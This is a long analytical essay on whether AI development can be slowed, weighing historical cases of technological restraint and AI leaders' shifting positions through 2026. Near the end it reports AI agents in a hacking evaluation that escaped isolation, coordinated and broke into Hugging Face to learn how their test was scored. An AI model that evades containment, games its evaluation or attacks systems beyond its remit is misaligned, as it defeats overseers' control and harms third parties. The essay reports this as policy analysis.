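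Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions on which separate civilizations converged, but Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. In *No True Scotland*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas warns against dismissing such cases by saying that these societies were not truly technological, since someone who excludes every exception can't be proved wrong. The Aztec case counts against the claim that all societies develop the same things in the same order. It is weaker evidence about the United States and China, which watch each other constantly and copy what works.

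Dafoe's mechanism gives the inevitability argument its best historical support, but it doesn't support the conclusion that people should welcome what arrives. Competition selects for technologies that make their owners powerful, and these can make most people's lives worse. The mechanism also works by trial and error. If a technology destroyed the society that built it, other societies could learn to avoid it, but only if they survived. An AI that its makers couldn't control might leave no survivors.

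### Ten kinds of restraint

Grace disputes the claim that valuable technologies always arrive. She lists ten areas where she thinks concern about safety or ethics has made progress or uptake much slower than it could have been. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering, recreational drugs and several kinds of weapon. One of her medical examples is a vaccine against strep A bacteria, which kill about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

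This list shows that deliberate delay is common. It is less useful for judging whether anyone can stop a technology everywhere, because most entries are a line or two long and some describe local restraint. France banned fracking in 2011, for example, while American companies used it to make the United States the world's largest gas producer. The vaccine ban also shows that caution can lead to deaths. Four of the areas have histories detailed enough to show why people held back and for how long.

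### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the most worrying experiments. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues did.

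In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the pause with rules that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Some work also required bacteria so weakened that they could not live outside the laboratory, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. Scientists used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and it went on sale in 1982.

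Asilomar is evidence that competitors can agree to slow down a valuable technology, though not that they can prevent one, since nobody there gave up genetic engineering. The scientists were rivals for prizes, and no treaty bound them. Agreement was easier because the field was small, the pause lasted only about seven months, and an escaped microbe would have infected the researchers first. They also had little money at stake, because most worked for universities and Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Berg later said that commercial interests would make such a meeting much harder to repeat. AI companies have already raised billions of dollars, so they have far more money at stake than the scientists at Asilomar did.

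### Cloned and gene-edited children

In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States has no federal ban, though several states do. Scientists in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018, which removed much of the doubt that the method could work in primates. Three decades after Dolly's birth, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

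Restraint on human cloning has been strong without a binding worldwide treaty, partly because cloning is dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die young or are born with defects. A doctor who tried to clone a person would risk the child's death and a prison sentence. There is also little demand. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, and a dictator who wanted cloned soldiers would have to wait about 18 years for them to grow up.

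Editing the genes of an embryo has more obvious medical uses. The edits change every cell of the future child and can be passed on to later generations. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such work a specific crime.

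He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment shows that a norm held by nearly all scientists can fail to stop one determined person, but also that a breach need not start a race. Other laboratories did not hurry to catch up, and China punished He even though his work had put the country first. Grace finds it striking that countries restrained themselves without coordinating, since she thinks the technology could make them more competitive. The restraint may not last. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, though they said they would not use edited embryos to start pregnancies until it was safe.

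### Nuclear power

Barnett and colleagues accept that nuclear power is tightly regulated, and mention the view that people nearly ended it in the United States. That is an exaggeration, since the country still produces more nuclear electricity than any other. But American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Most of the collapse came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities expected, interest rates were high, and building costs kept rising, partly because of new safety rules. It is therefore hard to say how much of the decline came from deliberate restraint and how much from reactors being a bad investment.

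Austria rejected nuclear power in a November 1978 referendum, with 50.5% voting against it, and never ran the reactor it had finished at Zwentendorf. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, while France, which has little coal or oil of its own, still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants.

Japan, a rich country in a competitive region, gave up nuclear power at great expense, but only for a few years. Reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima disaster in 2011. By May 2012 all of them were offline. Japan could do without them because it could buy foreign gas and coal, which it did in large amounts. It has since restarted some of the reactors.

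### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and that a country with nuclear weapons didn't need them. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research a cheap way to kill on a vast scale. A leading power can therefore have a selfish reason not to develop a technology if its rivals could easily copy the results.

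The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the program, some of them trying to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the deception after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the program's institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the deception in 1992.

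The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest historical warning about agreements to restrain AI. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades, while its rivals had suspicions but no proof. Fear that the United States was cheating too helped drive the program. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, said he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own work until he visited their abandoned facilities in 1991. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet program and reassured Soviet scientists that the United States had ended its own.

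### Substitutes and slow advantages

Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint in such cases works only where a technology has good substitutes or its advantages arrive slowly. This fits much of the record beyond their own examples of nuclear power and cloning. Parents who want to avoid an inherited disease, for example, can usually screen embryos instead of editing them. Recombinant DNA had no good substitute and promised quick benefits, and scientists postponed it only for months.

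Biological weapons fit this pattern less well. Nixon could do without them because the United States had nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and built biological ones anyway. Having a substitute makes it easier for a country to hold back, but doesn't ensure that it will.

Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the true test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. But more than thirty countries have considered or pursued nuclear weapons at some point, and nine have them today. Sweden had the knowledge and industry to build a bomb but dropped its program in the 1960s. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

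A defender of the essay could answer that American protection gave many of these countries a substitute for their own bombs. That is true of West Germany and Japan. But if an alliance counts as a substitute, then governments can negotiate substitutes, and a technology that lacks one now may not always lack one. Even so, restraint by most countries kept the number of nuclear powers low but did not stop the bomb from being built. If the main danger from AI comes from the first uncontrollable system, having nine builders instead of thirty would not be much of a success.

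In each failure of control that Barnett and colleagues cite, authorities tried to keep something that already existed away from people who wanted it and could easily copy it. Catholic monarchies tried to censor printing, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machines in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in back door for the government, but encryption software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years. None of these authorities had an agreement with the rivals who would gain from a copy. The cases are therefore good evidence that governments can't easily stop a finished AI model from spreading once someone has leaked it, but poor evidence about whether the few organizations able to build the next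 one could agree to wait.

AI must also meet the condition of giving a "quick, overwhelming" advantage. In Grace's game, a player who thinks AI is dangerous enough has nothing to gain by building it. Someone who uses history to argue that nobody can resist building AI is therefore assuming that its builders will gain from it.

### Choosing what comes first

Drago's main reply to the essay is that even if people can't refuse a technology forever, they can often develop a safer one first. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) defines the idea as reducing the development of dangerous technologies while speeding up those that increase safety. Drago's example is computer security, where tools for attack don't in principle have to come before tools for defense.

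His best historical case is renewable energy. For a long time, fossil fuels had no substitute at a similar price. Governments and investors worried about climate change put money into solar and wind power before either was competitive, and costs fell as manufacturers gained experience. Renewables can now often compete with coal and gas. This undermines the Mechanize reply even on its own terms, because the substitute that makes fossil fuels easier to restrain exists only because people decided to create it.

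Solar power also shows how slow and incomplete steering can be. Solar took about half a century to go from a costly power source for satellites to a cheap one for cities, and the world burned enormous amounts of fossil fuel in the meantime. Drago concedes that there may be less time to steer AI. Another of his cases, the Apollo program, put people on the moon long before any market would have paid for it, and gave makers of integrated circuits an early customer. But the United States paid for Apollo largely to beat the Soviet Union, so the program also shows how rivalry can determine what people build.

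Drago wants AI developers to concentrate on tools that help people work, models that serve one person's interests, and powerful systems limited to narrow fields such as biology. He expects workers threatened by automation to pay for tools that keep them employable, but they can do so only while they still earn wages, so he thinks the effort has to start now. Barnett and colleagues would answer that full automation will be cheaper in the end. They may be right, and Drago says he can't guarantee success. But even if full automation eventually wins out, a decade in which AI mostly assists workers would matter a great deal to people who have jobs today.

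### The race for the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of scientists building a weapon because they feared that worse people would build it first. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realized that this might lead to a bomb. He helped write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Nobody could then rule out a German bomb, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists and controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia.

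Szilard also tried to slow Germany down by persuading physicists to keep their results secret. The first attempt failed in 1939 when a group in Paris published anyway. From 1940, American and British physicists mostly complied, and Grace describes how journals could record who had made a discovery and publish the details later. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and urged Joseph Stalin to build one.

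By early 1942 the German army had decided that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, though German physicists continued a small project to build a reactor. The Allies didn't know about the decision, and that year the United States launched the Manhattan Project, which grew to employ more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. They showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which meant the Americans and British had been racing alone for more than two years.

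Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the atomic bomb project because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. They let him go in December on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Almost nobody at Los Alamos knew that he had refused to continue, so his case did not test Glover's point that a refusal can influence other people.

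Rotblat later described why others stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about using it could wait until afterwards. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. In his judgement, most scientists were content to let others decide. Officials also had reason to press on, because the factories making uranium and plutonium were only beginning to produce enough for a weapon, and stopping then would have meant explaining to Congress what the money had bought. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying as early as March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

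Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

Both sides of the inevitability debate can use this history. Rotblat's departure delayed nothing, as the replaceability claim predicts. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so the technology would probably have arrived without the Manhattan Project. It might have arrived much later, though, because Soviet scientists worked from stolen American designs. But Germany had a head start and chose not to race because its army expected no quick advantage. The Manhattan Project began because of fear of a German bomb and continued after that fear had gone, since nobody had decided in advance what evidence would justify stopping. An AI company that says it must hurry because of a reckless rival could avoid that mistake by stating what it would do if the rival turned out to be far behind.

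### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States again raced against a rival it had misjudged. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

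The missile gap was in America's favor. By September 1961 analysts had photographs from the first spy satellites and cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four, and the United States already had several times as many.

After learning the truth, Kennedy's administration still deployed 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles, partly because the Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted even more. Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, and his successors built long-range ones until they had more than the United States, around 1970. The missile gap shows that the kind of suspicion that starts a race in Grace's game can lead countries to build weapons even when it is false, and that military services and politicians who gain from the race may keep it going after the mistake is corrected.

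Reconnaissance satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missiles without asking permission. The first treaty limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, depended on these satellites for verification.

### What gets left out of the record

Anyone counting cases on either side is working from a skewed sample, because people remember the technologies that surround them and forget the ones that nobody built. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that many strategically promising technologies were delayed or abandoned even though people at the time thought they were inevitable. American engineers worked for years on nuclear-powered aircraft. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted a weapon of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet planners proposed a national computer network, which rival officials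 blocked. Few people have heard of these projects, because they left little behind except documents, some of them still secret.

Maas, who wrote the essay, has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and cautions that many need much more investigation. Some will turn out to be projects that didn't work. Nuclear aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew and became less useful once missiles could do the same job, so abandoning them took little restraint. On one account, electric cars lost to gasoline cars in the early twentieth century partly because people saw gasoline cars as more masculine, but poor batteries may be enough to explain it.

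Ogburn and Thomas's list has the opposite bias, since it includes only inventions that more than one person made independently. Neither collection can show how often people succeed in holding back a valuable technology. To estimate that, a historian would need to list the technologies that experts in, say, 1950 considered feasible and valuable, and find out what happened to each. This method would still miss any idea that people rejected before writing it down.

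AI also differs from the technologies in this record. The projects that countries abandoned on their own would often have produced nothing useful until the end of a long and uncertain program, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next. AI is useful in almost every industry, so a delay would hurt more people than the ban on cloning did. AI development is faster too. The sixteen months between the Asilomar meeting and the American guidelines would be long enough for AI companies to release several generations of models.

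In another respect, AI may be easier to restrain than most of these technologies. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, nearly all of which come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nuclear weapons, unlike encryption software, had a similar bottleneck, because enriching uranium or making plutonium required large plants that were expensive to build and hard to hide. Once a company has trained a model, though, a thief can copy it as easily as encryption software and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

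## What AI companies have said and done about slowing down

Heads of AI companies have used the inevitability argument for more than ten years, first as a reason to start companies and later as a reason not to slow down. In 2026, several publicly changed their minds about slowing down. Their emails, charters and essays show that they dropped some steps of the argument and kept others.

### A reason to start a company

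On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, while its staff earned start-up pay. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

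Altman gave no reason for thinking that Google would be a bad choice, so his step from a forecast to a plan was unsupported. A follow-up email of June 24, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, described a mission to "create the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman and Musk had also discussed a public letter about regulation. Altman advised waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing it, and Musk agreed. They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

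The email treats AI development as a race among a fixed number of builders, but the number grew. Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed an open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The plan to get ahead of Google therefore ended with at least three new companies competing against it. Nobody can know how fast or how carefully Google would have worked alone, but "someone else will do it" is a poor excuse when taking part adds to the total effort, as it did here.

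In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

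OpenAI's promise assumes that AGI is coming, but not that OpenAI has to build it first. Rivals would have less reason to hurry if they believed it. But OpenAI kept the right to judge which rivals shared its values and how close they were to AGI. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing at the end of that year.

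*Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 statement by Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult because its benefits were so large, it was getting cheaper to build every year, and more and more groups were trying to build it. The statement also called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on", which restates the conclusion without supporting it. It said that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

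Yet in the same 2023 statement, OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers could agree, backed by an international organization, to limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year. They thus thought that stopping AI was close to impossible but a speed limit was feasible. Amodei rejected the idea of a speed limit in January 2026 and asked for one in September.

### Effective accelerationism

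Effective accelerationists oppose all limits on the speed of AI development. Their movement began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He and a pseudonymous co-author set out the movement's theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

Verdon and his co-author start from a hypothesis in physics that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself into forms, such as living things, that capture and use up more of it. Intelligence helps living things find more energy, and markets and technology do the same for whole civilizations. The two infer that the universe favors civilizations that grow and become smarter, and that civilizations that refuse to grow will lose out to them. They also think this growth is good. They measure progress largely by how much energy a civilization can put to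 use, and have no special loyalty to biological life, so they wouldn't count it as a failure if machines carried intelligence further than people could.

The physics is too general to support the forecast. Venus receives more sunlight than Earth and sheds the energy without life or computers. A nuclear war would also release energy quickly, but that doesn't make one certain. Even if thermodynamics did favor intelligence over billions of years, we couldn't use it to predict whether AI will surpass people in 2028 or 2128. Every living thing tends towards death, so the universe's tendency towards an outcome is even weaker evidence that the outcome is good.

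According to the movement's early writings, the reason to promote something unstoppable is that whoever gets there first will have great influence over what follows. If so, the outcome still depends partly on people's choices, which raises the question of whether those in the lead are choosing well.

The investor Marc Andreessen praised Verdon in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 but relied less on physics. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that causing these preventable deaths is a form of murder. This is the medical argument for speed without Bostrom's allowance for the risk that AI kills everyone. The accusation of murder also makes sense only if people can slow AI down.

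### Why Amodei called slowing down untenable

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He makes this argument near the end of the 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI, which he published on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Because Amodei accepts that AI may be catastrophically dangerous, his version of the inevitability argument deserves more attention than one from somebody who sees no danger.

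He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that such systems almost "emerge spontaneously" from suitable data and enough computing power. He thought their creation had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, or arguably since people learned to control fire.

He argued that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world stopped, whether by agreement or by government order, he said authoritarian countries would continue. He couldn't see how to persuade those countries to stop, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

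Amodei allowed for "a slight moderation". He argued that democracies could hold authoritarian countries back by a few years by denying them the chips and chipmaking machines they need to build powerful AI. Democracies could then "spend" some of that lead on building AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. A common legal framework of industry standards and regulation could manage the race between companies at home.

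He was not hopeful even about this. American policymakers had largely rejected both chip export controls and modest regulation, and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year that companies could earn from AI. He called this "the trap" and argued that AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to restrain at all.

The remark about the transistor supports only the claim that AI would come eventually. Engineers built the first transistor in 1947, and almost eighty years later powerful AI had still not arrived. A simple method for building AI can also require expensive chips. Amodei's own plan depends on this, because withholding chips could delay a country by years only if knowing the method isn't enough.

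His claim that rivals would be "nearly" as fast implies that a company's refusal would cause some delay. His argument therefore depends mostly on authoritarian countries and the lack of enforcement. These are serious obstacles, but they reflect the state of politics and inspection in early 2026. A reliable way to check on foreign data centers would weaken this part of the argument, even though the transistor would be as important as before.

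Earlier in the essay, Amodei also wrote that there was a decent chance that "much more significant action" would eventually be justified, if stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger appeared. In the meantime, he recommended limited rules.

### From limited rules to an option to slow down

In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* still called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments in the AI race. The company's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, had a different emphasis. It reported that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, but said that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, "is not inevitable".

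Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote the post. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes their main recommendation, that the world should have a way to "slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. Clark told CNN that he felt he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

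According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic would pause only if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. A company might set this condition because it would prefer to stop if others did too, as in an assurance game, or because it wanted credit for caution and expected nobody to accept.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) criticized the post, comparing it to the 2023 call for a pause and pointing out that three years later, humans were still around and American unemployment was only 4.3%. The lack of disasters from earlier models is limited evidence about an AI that can build its successor, which would be a new development, though it is a fair reply to anyone who had predicted disaster by 2026. A Council on Foreign Relations article on why the race can't slow down objected that Anthropic was proposing an extremely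 complex form of arms control.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), thought Anthropic should start with itself. He proposed that whichever laboratory has the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That doesn't quite follow, because another laboratory could use the model to build a better one. But the proposal would at least stop the leader from using its best model to extend its lead, and Anthropic was doing the opposite of what he proposed. Howard doesn't want a slowdown. He was testing whether Anthropic would follow its own recommendation even if that put it at a disadvantage.

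Amodei's own position had moved by June, though less far. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency because the exact form of the risks was unclear, but that now "the risks are clearly here". His chief example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed people responsible for computer security around the world. He wanted the government to test powerful models and block dangerous ones, much as it does with aircraft. He thought stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but advised against acting too early. Blocking a dangerous model can delay its release, but he was not yet proposing to limit how fast AI improves.

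### The staff statement

In July, employees of several rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. The signatories warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

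The request is narrower than the title suggests, because the signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who opposed a slowdown in 2026 could sign to have the option later, which helps explain the range of people who did. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Sutskever, who had helped write OpenAI's 2023 statement and by then ran his own company, also signed. He commented that the plan would work only if countries carried it out together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

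Some comments describe the race much as game theorists do. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Unlike private doubts, a public list of names can reduce the mutual suspicion that starts a race in an assurance game.

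The statement can't show what most AI workers think, because those who disagreed had no list to sign. But its more than a thousand signers are among the people best placed to judge how hard a slowdown would be, and they thought one was worth preparing for. This rebuts the idea that everyone who understands the technology considers its pace beyond control.

### The break-in and the September essays

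Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an August 2026 investigation, the evaluation organization METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack the platform, and their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

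News of the break-in came shortly after the staff statement, according to the writer Jasmine Sun in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, so it can't explain why people signed. But it made the danger easier to describe. Sun thought it had brought AI safety specialists together with members of the public who already disliked AI companies and their data centers.

On September 6, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki 2026) on the company's website. He believed that no laboratory understood how to align and monitor AI well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Mint, *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until companies shared safety standards, and he called for international coordination.

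Pachocki's view, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in a reply also titled *An Alien Mind*, is that people can steer progress in AI and have so far mostly steered it towards systems that improve themselves. If that's right, self-improving AI is on its way partly because laboratories chose to work on it.

Six days later, Amodei published his change of mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted group, sacrificing themselves for the others' success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet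 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic had seen similar but milder incidents, so he didn't treat the break-in as OpenAI's failure alone.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models could barely act in the world then, so he saw little use for the extra time. He compared studying them to learn how to control powerful AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that researchers now had models worth studying and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his proposed uses for the time, including aligning models, examining what happens inside them and testing them in ways they can't evade. Bostrom had reached a similar view about when safety research is most useful.

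The essay proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Dario Amodei's rivals answered within a day or so. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster, and warned against letting a handful of organizations control it.

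They agreed on less than the headlines implied. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk didn't endorse any particular policy. Altman and Amodei disagreed about competition law, which can forbid rivals to coordinate. Amodei wanted the government to grant an exemption, while Altman saw no need to wait for one before starting work. They may have been thinking of different steps. A company can admit evaluators without coordinating with its rivals, but an agreement among competitors to release better products more slowly is the kind competition law exists to prevent.

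### How much of the January argument survives

In September Amodei asked for the substantial slowing he had treated as a fantasy in January. He had always allowed for a slight moderation, using some of the lead over authoritarian countries, so his September position can be read as an extension of the earlier one. But he had also written in January that powerful AI might be as little as one or two years away. On that timescale, an extra year or two would roughly double the wait, so it is hard to call slight.

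He has not accepted that anyone could or should stop. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on November 30, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development remains "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that he was convinced of the need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Side by side, his positions look like this:

| Question | January 2026 | September to November 2026 |
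|---|---|---|
| Should the world stop or pause AI? | Untenable | Infeasible and undesirable |
| Should companies slow down substantially? | Untenable | Yes, together and with government help |
| Where would the time come from? | A lead protected by limits on chip exports | The same lead, and agreed limits on the pace |
| Would authoritarian countries agree to restraint? | He saw no way to persuade them | Worth trying, if others can check that they comply |

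Amodei has therefore withdrawn the claim that democracies can't substantially slow AI, but he still claims they can't stop it. His estimate of the danger has changed, and so has his willingness to ask for coordination. He still thinks a country that stops alone will be overtaken. Bauschard (2026) complains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, so this premise, which has changed the least, may also need the most evidence.

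To his credit, his change of mind was consistent with what he had said in January, that stronger action would need stronger evidence of danger. But it also shows that "fundamentally" was too strong a word. The obstacles to a slowdown were much the same in September as in January, since nobody had found a way to enforce an agreement with China. Greater danger would not make an impossible slowdown possible, so it could change his advice only if slowing down had been possible but difficult, with drawbacks that the danger now outweighed.

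Amodei calls an indefinite pause "infeasible and undesirable," which leaves open whether he would favor one that included every relevant country and company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say. If Amodei would, his objection is about coordination, and better verification could remove it. If he wouldn't, his real reason for opposing a pause is that he wants the benefits of AI and thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz suspects he wouldn't, and complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely.

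Amodei has changed his view of the race's speed more than his case for being in it. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and so pushes others to copy its precautions. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a better answer than George's colleague had, because it includes a way for taking part to make the other builders safer instead of merely displacing one of them.

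But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The strategy's benefit has to outweigh that acceleration for it to be worthwhile, and nobody has measured either one. The strategy is also easier to defend for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival may copy a popular safety test to attract staff, but it has less reason to copy a six-month delay.

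### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics of the September essay soon asked who would profit if the industry followed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to go public and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, agrees that competition makes the dangers worse and supports regulation, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a more cynical reading, that the essay was marketing ahead of the share sale, but chooses to take Amodei at his word.

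According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories shape the rules and shut out everyone else, including new competitors. He also complains that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it off.

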